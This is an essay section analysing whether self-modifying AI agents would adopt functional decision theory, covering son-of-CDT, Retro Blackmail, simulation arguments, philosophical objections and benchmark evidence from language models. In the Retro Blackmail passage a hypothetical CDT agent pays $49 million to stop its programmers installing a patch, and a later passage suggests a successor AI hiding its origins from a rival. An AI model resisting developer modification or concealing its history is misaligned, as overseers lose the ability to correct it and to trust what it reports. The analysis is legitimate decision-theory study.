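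The change has to be hard to undo. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft tutorial from an online encyclopedia, describes a CDT agent waiting for the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Before she arrives, the agent would pay $100 for an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. If it later had an unexpected chance to pay another $100 to send the assistant away, it would do so, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. An agent that rewrites itself avoids the second payment because it no longer judges its options by what they would cause from that later point on.

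### Where the cut-off falls

Arbital illustrates the general rule with a CDT agent that gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am and will face Newcomb's problem at 9am. The agent wants its successor to take one box if the predictor scans the agent at 8am, but both boxes if she scanned it at 6am. A good predictor will foresee the rewrite from the 6am scan alone, so she is equally well informed in either case. The time of the scan still matters to the agent because it considers only what its rewrite will cause, and a rewrite at 7am can affect an 8am scan but not a 6am one.

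The same cut-off applies to copies. The successor cooperates with a clone made after 7am and defects against one made earlier, even though the earlier clone will have rewritten itself in the same way at 7am. In Arbital's summary, son-of-CDT follows a logical decision theory for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for those formed earlier. Because this rule is general, the agent can adopt it without knowing which problems its successor will meet.

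The summary slightly overstates which correlations the successor will take into account. A CDT agent has no reason to care about a new correlation unless its rewrite can affect the other party, as when someone scans or copies the new code. Suppose two AIs that have never affected each other come to reason alike after 7am because they read the same books. If one rewrites itself to cooperate, that won't cause the other to cooperate, so a CDT agent would not build a successor that treats their choices as linked. For the same reason, the successor would ignore an identical agent too far away for any signal to reach.

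At 7am, the CDT agent would rather turn itself into a successor with the cut-off than into a full FDT agent. FDT agents tend to leave Newcomb's problem with more money, even when the scan took place at 6am, but the CDT agent regards a prediction based on that scan as settled. Whatever the opaque box will contain, an FDT successor would leave $1,000 behind, while a successor with the cut-off would take it. If the predictor scans the agent again after the rewrite, both successors take one box. A CDT agent would be indifferent between them only if it expected every relevant dependence to run through its new code, and it might then choose FDT because it is simpler to write.

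Once the agent has become son-of-CDT, it judges every later rewrite by its 7am standards, so it has no reason to adopt FDT. An agent that makes the change at noon has a different cut-off. Soares and Fallenstein add that EDT is also unstable, for similar reasons. The decision theory a self-modifying agent ends up with therefore depends on which theory it starts with and when it can first modify itself.

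### Retro Blackmail

According to Soares and Fallenstein, the cut-off can still matter long after the events before it, because anyone who obtains the agent's original code can create a new problem based on an old dependence. Their example is called Retro Blackmail.

A researcher who is known to be honest has a wealthy AI's original source code. We can assume, as in the simpler version of the case, that she predicts perfectly from the code. She also has a computer virus that would do $150 million of damage to each of them. Once she releases it, she can stop it only if the AI pays her $100 million. She is risk-averse, so she will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. After she gets the code but before she decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. She knows this and allows for it in her prediction.

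The AI would do best to take this chance. The researcher would see from its original code that it was going to rewrite itself and refuse, so she would not release the virus and the AI would lose nothing.

A CDT agent doesn't see it this way, because it treats her prediction as independent of what it does now. Let q be the probability that she predicts the rewrite:

- If she predicts the rewrite, she does not release the virus, and the agent loses nothing whatever it does.
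- If she does not predict the rewrite, she releases the virus. An agent that has rewritten itself refuses to pay and loses $150 million. One that has not rewritten itself pays and loses $100 million.

By this reasoning, the rewrite can never help the agent and has an expected cost of (1 − q) × $50 million, so the agent declines it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects her $100 million.

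The agent might even pay to remain vulnerable. Suppose its programmers offer to install the rewrite as a patch. If the agent is certain that the researcher expects it to avoid the patch, then q is zero and the patch appears to cost it $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein say it would be willing to pay $49 million to prevent the installation. It would then lose $149 million in total, while an agent disposed to accept the patch would lose nothing.

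Choosing whole policies does not solve this problem. In ordinary blackmail, where the researcher studies the agent's current code, an updateless version of CDT refuses to pay because a policy of refusal causes her to leave it alone. In Retro Blackmail, the updateless agent pays because its present choice of policy has no causal effect on the original code, and it ignores logical dependence, FDT's other main idea. An FDT agent would accept the patch because it would reason that the version the researcher is studying will reach the same conclusion about the patch.

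A CDT agent would decline the rewrite even if offered it before the researcher had the code, because she will study the original version whenever she gets it. From the moment the agent exists, it regards that version's behaviour as separate from its own.

The researcher can profit on average without predicting perfectly. She gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so releasing the virus is worthwhile on average if the chance of payment is above 60%, though a risk-averse person would want better odds. To predict that the agent will pay, she only needs to know that it began with CDT and understand the argument above. She must, however, base her decision on the original code alone. If her decision also depended on the current code, the agent would have a causal reason to rewrite itself.

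### Bargaining with the successor

Yudkowsky himself denies that convergence is automatic. He wrote in 2018 that decision theory has multiple fixed points and that CDT evolves into the "weirder" son-of-CDT rather than FDT. He compared this to an AI's values, which self-improvement would not necessarily correct either.

In a Facebook discussion that year, the AI researcher Michael Cohen asked why this should worry anyone. He argued that if he trusted a CDT agent, he would also trust the successor it chose to give power to. Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the second player follows a logical decision theory and will predictably refuse any offer below $9.99, a CDT agent in the first player's position will offer $9.99, because keeping one cent is better than getting nothing.

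The CDT agent does badly in the other role too. In Arbital's version, which uses whole dollars and lets both players know each other's code, the agent with the logical decision theory gets $9 in either role. When it makes the offer, it offers the CDT agent $1, and the CDT agent accepts because $1 is better than nothing.

Cohen asked whether a CDT agent could foresee this and replace itself with something unexploitable before any rival appeared. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would expect the rival to keep refusing less than $9.99 whatever successor the agent built. The rival can infer from the CDT agent's reasoning that the successor will give in. The CDT agent does not believe its choice of successor can affect this inference, so it builds one that gives in. The problem has the same structure as Retro Blackmail, with a hard bargain in place of the virus. It also depends on the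 rival having a good model of the original agent. If the rival knew only the successor's code, the CDT agent would build a successor that resists.

Cohen doubted that the rival could define which agents to treat in this way. A CDT agent affects which later agents exist in many ways, and it is not obvious which of them are its "sons". The term cannot cover every agent created after it, because human causal decision theorists have already existed and every future AI would then qualify. Even an AI built to follow a logical decision theory might have a human creator with a CDT ancestor. Yudkowsky replied that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents should build in a "pretty convergent way", and that it is as well defined as CDT. Cohen still thought it could be "literally anything", depending on which adversaries were likely to exist.

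Cohen is right that the best successor depends on what the environment rewards. If powerful agents gave a fortune to everyone who followed alphabetical decision theory, a CDT agent that expected this would rewrite itself to follow alphabetical decision theory. By CDT's standards, the rule with the 7am cut-off is the best successor only if others respond to what the agent does and not to which algorithm it uses. But Yudkowsky's example can meet that condition. The rival only needs to predict the CDT agent's choice of successor and hold out if that successor would give in. It can do this without defining "offspring" or penalizing anyone for having the wrong ancestor.

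Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, questioned the assumption that the rival would know the successor's history. The successor would benefit from hiding where it came from. It might convince the rival that it had always followed a logical decision theory, or leave the rival unsure. Linsefors argued that the successor would then not be exploitable, given the right rewrites.

Concealment seems to work well against a rival with little information, such as an AI built by a distant civilization. Some people have suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI could reconstruct another's original code by simulating the history of the universe, but quantum randomness would leave it with an enormous number of possible histories to choose from. Concealment would be much harder on Earth, where the developers would probably have the original code and records of how they made it.

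Cohen also had a simpler objection, although he admitted that relying on it would concede a good deal. The first very capable AI might gain a large enough advantage to prevent anyone from building a rival. Son-of-CDT would still be exploitable in principle, but there would be no rival on Earth to exploit it.

### An agent that might be the prediction

So far we have assumed that the CDT agent knows it is the real agent and not part of someone's prediction. But an accurate predictor might simulate the agent, and the simulated agent would have the same thoughts as the real one. If the CDT agent cannot tell which it is, it may have a causal reason to act as FDT recommends without rewriting itself.

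Versions of this argument go back to at least 2005. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far it extends. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the predictor's simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box loses it $1,000. So taking one box is better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. With these stakes, a 0.1% chance of being the simulation is just enough to favour one box.

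The simulated agent must care about what the real one receives, since it will not get any money itself. This assumption would be strange for a purely selfish person, but it is more natural for an AI whose goals concern the outside world. A simulated AI that wants a disease cured would want the real one to have the resources to cure it.

Less accurate predictors complicate the probabilities. Cooper and colleagues describe one who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. If it lands heads, she fills the box at random. The agent therefore chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, which makes this a version of a probability puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Philosophers disagree about the agent's chance of being the simulation, which is 1/4 on a view called halfing and 1/3 on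 a view called thirding. The disagreement doesn't change which choice is better here, because taking one box comes out ahead by $249,250 on the first view and about $332,667 on the second.

The paper's general results use versions of thirding and cover some cases in which nobody runs a simulation. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that stops her forming memories and makes her choice on two separate awakenings. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she believes that Theodora will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ on each awakening. Theodora would cooperate with the same probability if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each awakening and followed the majority with probability 5/6, doing the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations, three for each awakening, and one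 real Dorothea, with a 6/7 chance that she is a simulation.

The same approach can change a CDT agent's answer in Retro Blackmail. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real AI or the researcher's simulation, and assumes that the other version will decline the patch. If it is the simulation, accepting the patch prevents the blackmail and saves the real AI $100 million. If it is the real AI, accepting increases its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Accepting is therefore better on average by 0.5 × $100 million − 0.5 × $50 million = $25 million. Under this assumption, the agent accepts whenever its chance of being the simulation is above 1/3. If it assumes instead that the other version will accept the patch, accepting is never worse.

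This seriously challenges the claim that CDT agents and their successors must pay in such cases, but the challenge has limits. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT allows include the one that looked best in advance, though CDT may allow worse ones too. Their methods also require other parties' behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's policy. They describe discontinuous cases in which no reasonable account of where the agent might be located always makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

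A bigger difficulty is that many predictions do not involve anything like a simulation. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. An agent that considers the problem at any later time will still favour taking both boxes by ordinary causal reasoning. They suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with a prediction anyway if it always matches what the agent does, on the grounds that only behaviour or function matters. Causal theorists could reasonably reject that step. If they do, the argument applies to a developer who predicts an AI's choice by running its code, but not to someone who makes a shrewd guess.

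### How much the gap would matter

The difference between son-of-CDT and FDT may rarely matter. A 2026 essay that recasts FDT as a theory of commitment argues in a footnote that humans, and probably almost all other agents, have little reason to worry about it, because nobody had predicted them in enough detail before they made their commitment. A predictor would need to distinguish an agent that was going to adopt FDT from one that was going to adopt a nearly identical rule with a cut-off, and few predictions are that precise.

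This is convincing for humans but less so for AI. Developers have the original program, can run it as often as they like, and may run thousands of copies at once. If those copies started with CDT and could rewrite themselves only after the copying, they would be in the same position as the agents at t = 3, and each would decline to become a cooperator. They might still cooperate because of contracts, reputation or shared goals, but their decision theory would not give them a reason to. Retro Blackmail also requires little precision, since the researcher only has to know that the agent began with CDT and will not accept the patch.

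But son-of-CDT treats predictions that people make before an AI exists as settled, which is important for the argument about threats against people in the past.

All of this concerns an agent that starts with CDT, but a superhuman AI might not. It could learn to reason in line with a logical decision theory while its abilities were still modest. Once it could rewrite itself, it would have no reason to add a cut-off, because its own theory would imply that the cut-off loses money. In an early LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that CDT was likely to arise except as a verbal theory that human philosophers defend.

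But an AI that had learned about FDT and still judged its own rewrites by what they would cause would build son-of-CDT. It would adopt FDT only if something other than CDT's recommendations changed how it makes choices before it settled on a successor.

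## Is functional decision theory sound enough to be adopted?

Philosophical argument might change how an AI makes choices, but a good reasoner would not be persuaded to adopt a theory that is empty or wrong. Critics say FDT is empty because its central question has no answer, so it recommends nothing, and wrong because it recommends acts no sane person would perform. Often the same people make both charges, although the two are somewhat in tension.

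### Supposing that a function gave another answer

An FDT agent evaluates each act it won't choose by supposing something logically impossible. An ordinary conditional, such as "If I had left earlier, I would have caught the train", starts from something that could have happened. On the usual philosophical account, we evaluate it by considering the possible world most like ours in which I left earlier. No possible world fits the FDT agent's supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such "counterpossible" reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

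Schwarz explains in his referee report why the gap is hard to fill. Mathematicians suppose false things when they prove a result by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, supposing that FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would imply that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

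An agent could refuse to draw all these consequences, but its probabilities would then break the usual laws, because it would remain certain of the basic rules of arithmetic while supposing something they refute. Schwarz also asks how far the imagined change should spread. Suppose FDT gives one answer to Newcomb's problem and another to some unrelated problem. If changing the first answer also changes the second, an agent might choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of what a different act would achieve in the other problem.

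Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function returned something else. This helps while the agent has not yet worked out what it will do, but less once it knows, because it must then reason about a statement it knows to be false.

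CDT also needs a diagram of what depends on what, but Judea Pearl showed how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment. Nobody has shown how to infer the logical diagram that Yudkowsky and Soares assume their agent has. In the LessWrong thread on a 2026 critique of FDT, some defenders reply that causation has unsettled foundations too, since it is unclear what an "intervention" ultimately is. That is true, but people can flip a switch and see which lamp goes out, whereas no experiment can make a function return a different output.

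The agent could instead ask an easier question, namely what it would expect if it learned that its algorithm returned a particular act. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), explains why FDT's supporters can't accept this substitute. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and a predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who has it. Learning that my algorithm returns "one box" is evidence that I lack the gene and that the box is full, so under this substitute I should take one box. But my choice doesn't affect the gene, just as smoking doesn't affect the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. The substitute turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT and brings back the advice not to smoke, which FDT was designed to avoid.

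Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless theories, largely accepts this diagnosis in his replies to MacAskill's essay. He considers logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, to be real progress, but so far it has produced only something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to FDT's suppositions. He says the problem would seem damning if any rival theory could avoid it, but he doubts any can. An AI is a program, and a program that can prove what it will do must still compare that act with alternatives it has, in effect, proved impossible.

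Schwarz disagrees about CDT. He says that when a causal theorist imagines taking one box, she also imagines her decision function returning "one box", and nothing about that scenario is impossible. He seems right about people, because their decision functions could have been different. Demski's worry is stronger for a program that knows its own code and holds it fixed. An AI might therefore need a theory of logical counterfactuals whatever decision theory it starts with. This gives it a reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee that FDT's will work.

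### Two calculators

FDT also requires a fact about which physical systems compute the agent's function, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows "–4" where ours shows "4", and "4" where ours shows "–4", but otherwise works identically. If the minus sign marks negative numbers in that country, as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If the sign marks positive numbers there, they run the same algorithm and write the answers differently. Neither machine changes physically between the two cases, so MacAskill concludes that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret them.

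In Newcomb's problem, whether FDT recommends taking one box or both could depend on how the predictor's simulation is interpreted. Defining "same algorithm" broadly doesn't help, because most accounts of physical computation allow one system to run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to mirror the agent's reasoning, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice of boxes.

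A reply in the LessWrong thread suggests that the agent needs only to work out whether its own output settles the other system's. Suppose an agent in a red room plays the prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room. They run the same program, but the twin's is written in a language that swaps capital and small letters. The agent reasons as follows:

- Suppose my program returns "cooperate" here.
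- If I swap "red" and "blue" throughout the computation, every step remains valid, so the program also cooperates in my twin's situation.
- Translating the program into the other language never changes what it does, so my twin cooperates.

The same steps show that if the agent defects, its twin defects. The agent therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, without having to ask what the symbols "really" mean.

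*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a post by a published decision theorist, turns this idea into a procedure. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for a way to relabel inputs and outputs so that its own decision process matches some process in the world, just as adding or removing a minus sign makes the two calculators match. It estimates how likely the match is to be real, and departs from CDT only if acting on the match has a higher expected value.

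In Newcomb's problem, only about a 0.1% chance of a match is enough to favour taking one box, just as a small chance of being a simulation was enough to persuade a CDT agent.

The procedure handles the calculator and economy cases well, the latter because nobody has found a match there that an agent could use. An agent can get evidence of a match in fairly ordinary ways, by comparing source code, testing both systems on many inputs, or running randomized trials of a predictor who claims a good record. However, two agents with different skill at finding matches will choose differently. The post also stipulates that choosing an output "sets" the matching process, without explaining why an agent should reason that way. It acknowledges that a predictor could defeat the procedure by rewarding the agent for choosing its second-best option.

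The indeterminacy hardly matters for an AI dealing with exact copies of itself, because the copies run the same algorithm by any reasonable standard. It matters much more when one party has only a rough idea of how the other thinks.

### Predictors who always agree

A newer objection from Bentham's Bulldog involves two predictors. One box holds $1,000. The other holds $3,000 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The first predictor checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. The second runs a simulation that is also 99.9% accurate and is wrong about exactly the same people. FDT supposedly recommends taking both boxes against the gene reader and one box against the simulator. Yet the two always make the same prediction, so it seems absurd to care which of them filled the box. If both sent in their predictions and only the first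 to arrive counted, nobody would care which arrived first.

The best answer is that FDT recommends taking both boxes in each case. As a reply in the same thread points out, the second predictor's simulation errs exactly when the gene and the choice differ, so its result always matches the gene. The agent's decision procedure doesn't affect the gene, so it doesn't affect the simulation's result either.

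Someone could argue that the simulation would have responded if the agent had reasoned differently, and that the two predictors just happen to agree about everybody who exists. FDT would then treat them differently, but this is no stranger than what CDT does. If two lamps have always been on or off together but my switch controls only one, their record gives me no reason to expect both to go out when I press it. The objection therefore adds little to the earlier one, that nobody has a general method for saying what the simulation would have done.

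A related objection from MacAskill matters more in practice, because predictors rarely simulate anyone. In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor asks only where the agent comes from. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill says this removes much of FDT's appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

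Demski is willing to accept that result for some weak predictors. *Pragmatic FDT* fully endorses it. The paper recommends taking both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, usually both if the predictor is a shrewd human with good instincts, and one if the predictor truly simulates the agent. An agent clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation should take one box if it is and both if it isn't. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor could reverse the right choice, but Demski answers that under expected utility, a tiny change can always reverse the choice between two nearly equal options.

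These replies make FDT more coherent and narrower. An agent that accepts them will often behave exactly like a CDT agent, even towards people who predict it fairly well.

### Bomb

The best-known case of apparently terrible advice is MacAskill's Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free but sets off the bomb inside, which will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She predicted by simulating the agent, and her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead, and will never face another prediction.

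MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so the bomb must be there by mistake. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that updateless theories then recommend Right, because the prediction didn't depend on how the agent responds to a bomb. In the hard version, the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note.

Suppose the agent values avoiding this death at $1 billion. Before the prediction, its two possible responses to a bomb have these expected costs:

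- Take Right: almost exactly $100, since the predictor nearly always foresees this and plants the bomb.
- Take Left: $1 billion × 1/1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000, or a quadrillionth of a dollar, since the predictor nearly always leaves the box empty.

After the agent has seen the bomb, the costs are:

- Take Right: $100.
- Take Left: $1 billion.

Nobody disputes these figures. A CDT agent that could commit itself before the prediction would choose Left, and an FDT agent knows that Left will now kill it. The disagreement is about which pair of figures should determine the choice once the agent sees the bomb. CDT and EDT use the second pair, and FDT uses the first.

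MacAskill supports the second pair with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent with no uncertainty about its situation or the results of its acts should choose the act with the best result. He thinks any plausible theory must respect this. Demski replies that seeing the bomb is like losing a bet that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, and that it was still a good bet despite the loss.

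The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a gambler who has lost has no choice left to make, while the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 and walk away. A closer comparison would be a gambler who learns the result before handing over the stake, but asking whether that gambler has reason to pay only restates the original question.

Some defenders say that the agent should take Left because it might be the predictor's simulation, in which case nobody burns. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows it is real. But if that knowledge can affect the agent's choice, the simulation lacks something relevant to the choice and should predict it less well. The commenter who noticed the ambiguity objects instead that a simulation that cares only about itself has no reason to save the real person $100. The same problem limited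 the similar argument for CDT agents.

The extreme numbers also make Bomb a poor guide to what an FDT agent would do in practice. If death is valued at $1 billion, Left is the better policy only when the predictor's error rate is below about one in ten million. Any realistic agent would have more doubt than that about the note, the predictor's record or its own eyesight, so FDT would recommend Right. But the principle doesn't depend on extreme numbers, because with a smaller penalty the same reasoning recommends a costly and useless act at ordinary levels of accuracy.

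In Schwarz's own example, a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting whether her victims will pay. Under FDT, the man should refuse, because refusing would make blackmail less likely in the first place. Schwarz finds this irrelevant to a man who is already being blackmailed. He calls FDT's advice "insane", but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

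He has a stranger case called Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have existed. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT tells him to have children. A CDT follower with the same father would also exist, but would avoid the misery by not having children. Like the person who takes Left, the FDT follower makes a sacrifice for something he already has.

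### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Long before FDT, philosophers described such cases by distinguishing between a rational act and a disposition that is beneficial to have. Derek Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker problem, imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber's threats will stop working. It is rational for the man to take the drug and become someone who acts irrationally, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

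Other philosophers have tried to close this gap. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* that if a disposition is rational to adopt, the acts that express it are rational too. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", the view that it is rational to carry out a good plan even when a step has become disadvantageous. Christopher Meacham proposed that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do. Schwarz complained that the paper he refereed did not discuss Gauthier's book or Justin Fisher's similar "disposition-based decision theory". He thought the paper made a significant point but needed clearer writing and better arguments. He denies that the editors rejected it because its authors were outsiders.

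Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by arguing that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Critics deny that this follows. MacAskill prefers to apply CDT separately to acts, characters and rules. On that view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a decision theory is a theory of rational choice and was never meant to be a manual for programming an AI.

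That last remark may be fair to philosophers, but it is a large concession about machines, because whoever programs an AI, including the AI itself, will care which disposition gets the best results. Even so, the best disposition need not be FDT. Schwarz says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would give it CDT and make it care what happens to others. Such an agent would refuse blackmail if it had enough pride, and would cooperate with its twin if it cared enough about it. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation almost never arises. He had people in mind, though, and programs meet predictors and copies of themselves more often than people do.

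### FDT as a theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Elias Schmied, July 2026) proposes a compromise in which critics keep the word "rational" and the theories that go with it, while FDT's supporters describe their subject as the study of commitment. Schmied argues that, since everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance is sometimes worthwhile, an agent should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In Bomb, such an agent takes Left out of loyalty to its past self, and nobody has to call that rational. Schmied regards Meacham's theory as the closest academic relative of FDT, but thinks Meacham made it harder to accept by calling such acts rational.

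Wei Dai, who devised UDT, objected in the comments on Schmied's essay. He thinks the meaning of "rational" is the more important issue. Until someone rules out a simpler account on which we should always do what is rational, he doesn't want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational.

The proposal removes part of the dispute, since much of the argument about Bomb is about what to call the person who takes Left. *Pragmatic FDT* similarly concludes that critics judge the losing branch while defenders judge the policy. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent makes the related suggestion that people's decision theories are fine, but that people fail to formalize problems with very good predictors. But formalizing Bomb as a game doesn't settle the dispute, because game theorists often reject strategies that require a player to do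 something self-defeating when the relevant point in the game arrives.

The proposal also doesn't cover an agent that never had a chance to commit. In a follow-up essay, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Schmied describes an AI that is blackmailed the instant it is created, before it can modify itself or make any promise, so it has no commitment to honour by refusing. Schmied argues that FDT's advice to refuse makes sense here only on some unusual view of reality, for example that the AI may exist only as a possibility in the blackmailer's reasoning. He is sympathetic to such views but says that FDT's supporters should state them openly.

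Some of his readers replied that a player in a single game of poker will fold if a die roll selects that move, even if raising would pay better, and that nobody calls this metaphysics. The comparison fails because refusing the blackmailer leaves the AI much worse off. In an equilibrium of the poker game, a player randomizes only between moves with equal expected value, so folding does not lower the player's expected winnings.

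The reason for committing also affects what the commitment covers. A CDT agent that commits because of the effects of committing will leave out predictions it can no longer influence, as son-of-CDT does. It would commit to everything FDT requires only if it already accepted FDT's view of those predictions. To decide what to commit to when dealing with a merely similar agent, it would also need an account of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has supplied.

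### Which earlier beliefs?

FDT and UDT agents choose a policy using beliefs they held before making their observations. In a thought experiment, the author supplies those beliefs, but a real agent has to decide which earlier point to take them from.

MacAskill objected that an agent choosing by its old beliefs would order an avocado sandwich even after tasting avocado and hummus and preferring hummus. But an updateless agent can respond to evidence, as Dai's urn example showed. Demski pointed out that even by the old beliefs, "order whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than always ordering avocado.

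A harder question is which beliefs an agent should use to choose its policy. In counterfactual mugging, paying looks best to an agent that uses its beliefs from just before the coin toss, when it already knows what the predictor is offering. An agent that uses its beliefs from before it had heard of the predictor must also consider predictors who might have rewarded people for refusing. If it thought such predictors equally likely and equally generous, the possible rewards would cancel out, leaving only the $1,000 cost of paying.

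The theory doesn't specify how many of its observations an agent should set aside, and setting aside all of them has stranger results. A commenter on Schmied's essay notes that we believe our values are common in the universe mostly because of what we have observed. An agent that set those observations aside might give more weight to values it doesn't share. Schmied replied that it would then have no reason to believe in a large universe either, and that it makes little sense to forget one fact but keep the other.

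Mathematical knowledge is even more troublesome. If the coin is replaced with the question of whether some distant digit of pi is even, an agent that hasn't calculated the digit might treat this as a fair toss, but it is unclear whether it should still do so after calculating it. Martín Soto, in a 2023 draft that a commenter quotes under the follow-up essay, explains why this is harder than the ordinary case. A predictor can find out what an agent would do if a coin had landed the other way by showing the agent's program a different coin, which creates no contradiction. But an agent shown a false digit can work out the real one in its head and notice that the predictor is lying. The predictor would have to falsify that part of the agent's thinking, and nobody has a principled way of identifying it.

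An updateless agent that uses very early beliefs gains the most from being predictable, but those beliefs may be badly wrong, and it has given up the usual way of correcting them. Using later beliefs would make it better informed, but it would then behave more like an agent that simply updates and gain less from being predictable. Two superhuman AIs could both be updateless and still disagree about whether to pay, because they started from different beliefs.

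### What a better reasoner might conclude

If the critics are right that there is no fact about what would follow if an algorithm had a different output, or about which systems run the same algorithm, a superhuman AI could not settle on FDT as written. It might still cooperate with its exact copies, since EDT and the pragmatic procedure recommend that too. In less clear cases, AIs would have no fact to converge on, and different AIs would adopt different conventions about what counts as a match, perhaps because of how people had trained them.

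If MacAskill is right about Guaranteed Payoffs, the AI would reject FDT as an account of rational choice but could still find FDT-like dispositions useful. How closely its behaviour matched FDT's recommendations would depend on when and why it acquired those dispositions. It would have no reason to extend them to predictions that were already complete, or to cases in which it expected to gain nothing by being predictable.

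Yudkowsky and Soares may instead be right that the gaps are technical. A more capable mind could then fill them and adopt the resulting theory, but nobody has yet stated that theory. The existing candidates disagree about the gene reader, against which an updateless form of EDT takes one box and the pragmatic procedure takes both. Neither determines which prior to use. Saying that a superhuman AI would follow "something like FDT" therefore does not settle what it would do when the predictor is a poor copy of the AI, or when the answer depends on how much of its knowledge the AI sets aside.

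For predicting whether an AI would adopt functional decision theory, the indeterminacy objection is more serious than the Bomb thought experiment. The debate over Bomb has reached a stalemate about which acts count as rational, but an AI could take either side and still build itself to be predictable. It could not build in a rule that doesn't specify which predictions depend on the AI's decision.

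## What do today's AI systems and their training suggest?

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, can answer questions about Newcomb's problem and play games against copies of themselves. As far as anyone outside the companies that build them knows, nobody deliberately gave them a decision theory. Their tendencies come from the text they learned from and the training that followed, so they offer some evidence about how an AI comes to make choices when nobody has picked a theory for it.

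### Questions with and without agreed answers

Much of this evidence comes from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second specialist, Emery Cooper, checked the answers. Of these, 407 are capability questions, such as "What would CDT recommend in this scenario?", whose answers specialists can agree on whatever theory they favour. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions.

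Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, answers 98% of the DTBench capability questions correctly. Those questions make up 20% of the index, which covers reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle. Another 20% tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, and the remaining 60% tests how well it judges arguments about philosophy, AI risk and similar subjects. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, well below an estimated ceiling of about 91. Today's models have nearly mastered working out what each decision theory recommends, but they are noticeably worse at judging the kind of argument that might establish which theory is right.

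### A trend away from CDT

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that scored higher on the capability questions also tended to agree more with EDT on the attitude questions. Anthropic found the same pattern with newer models when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, and again in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The card also reports that agreement with EDT rises when a model does more computation before answering.

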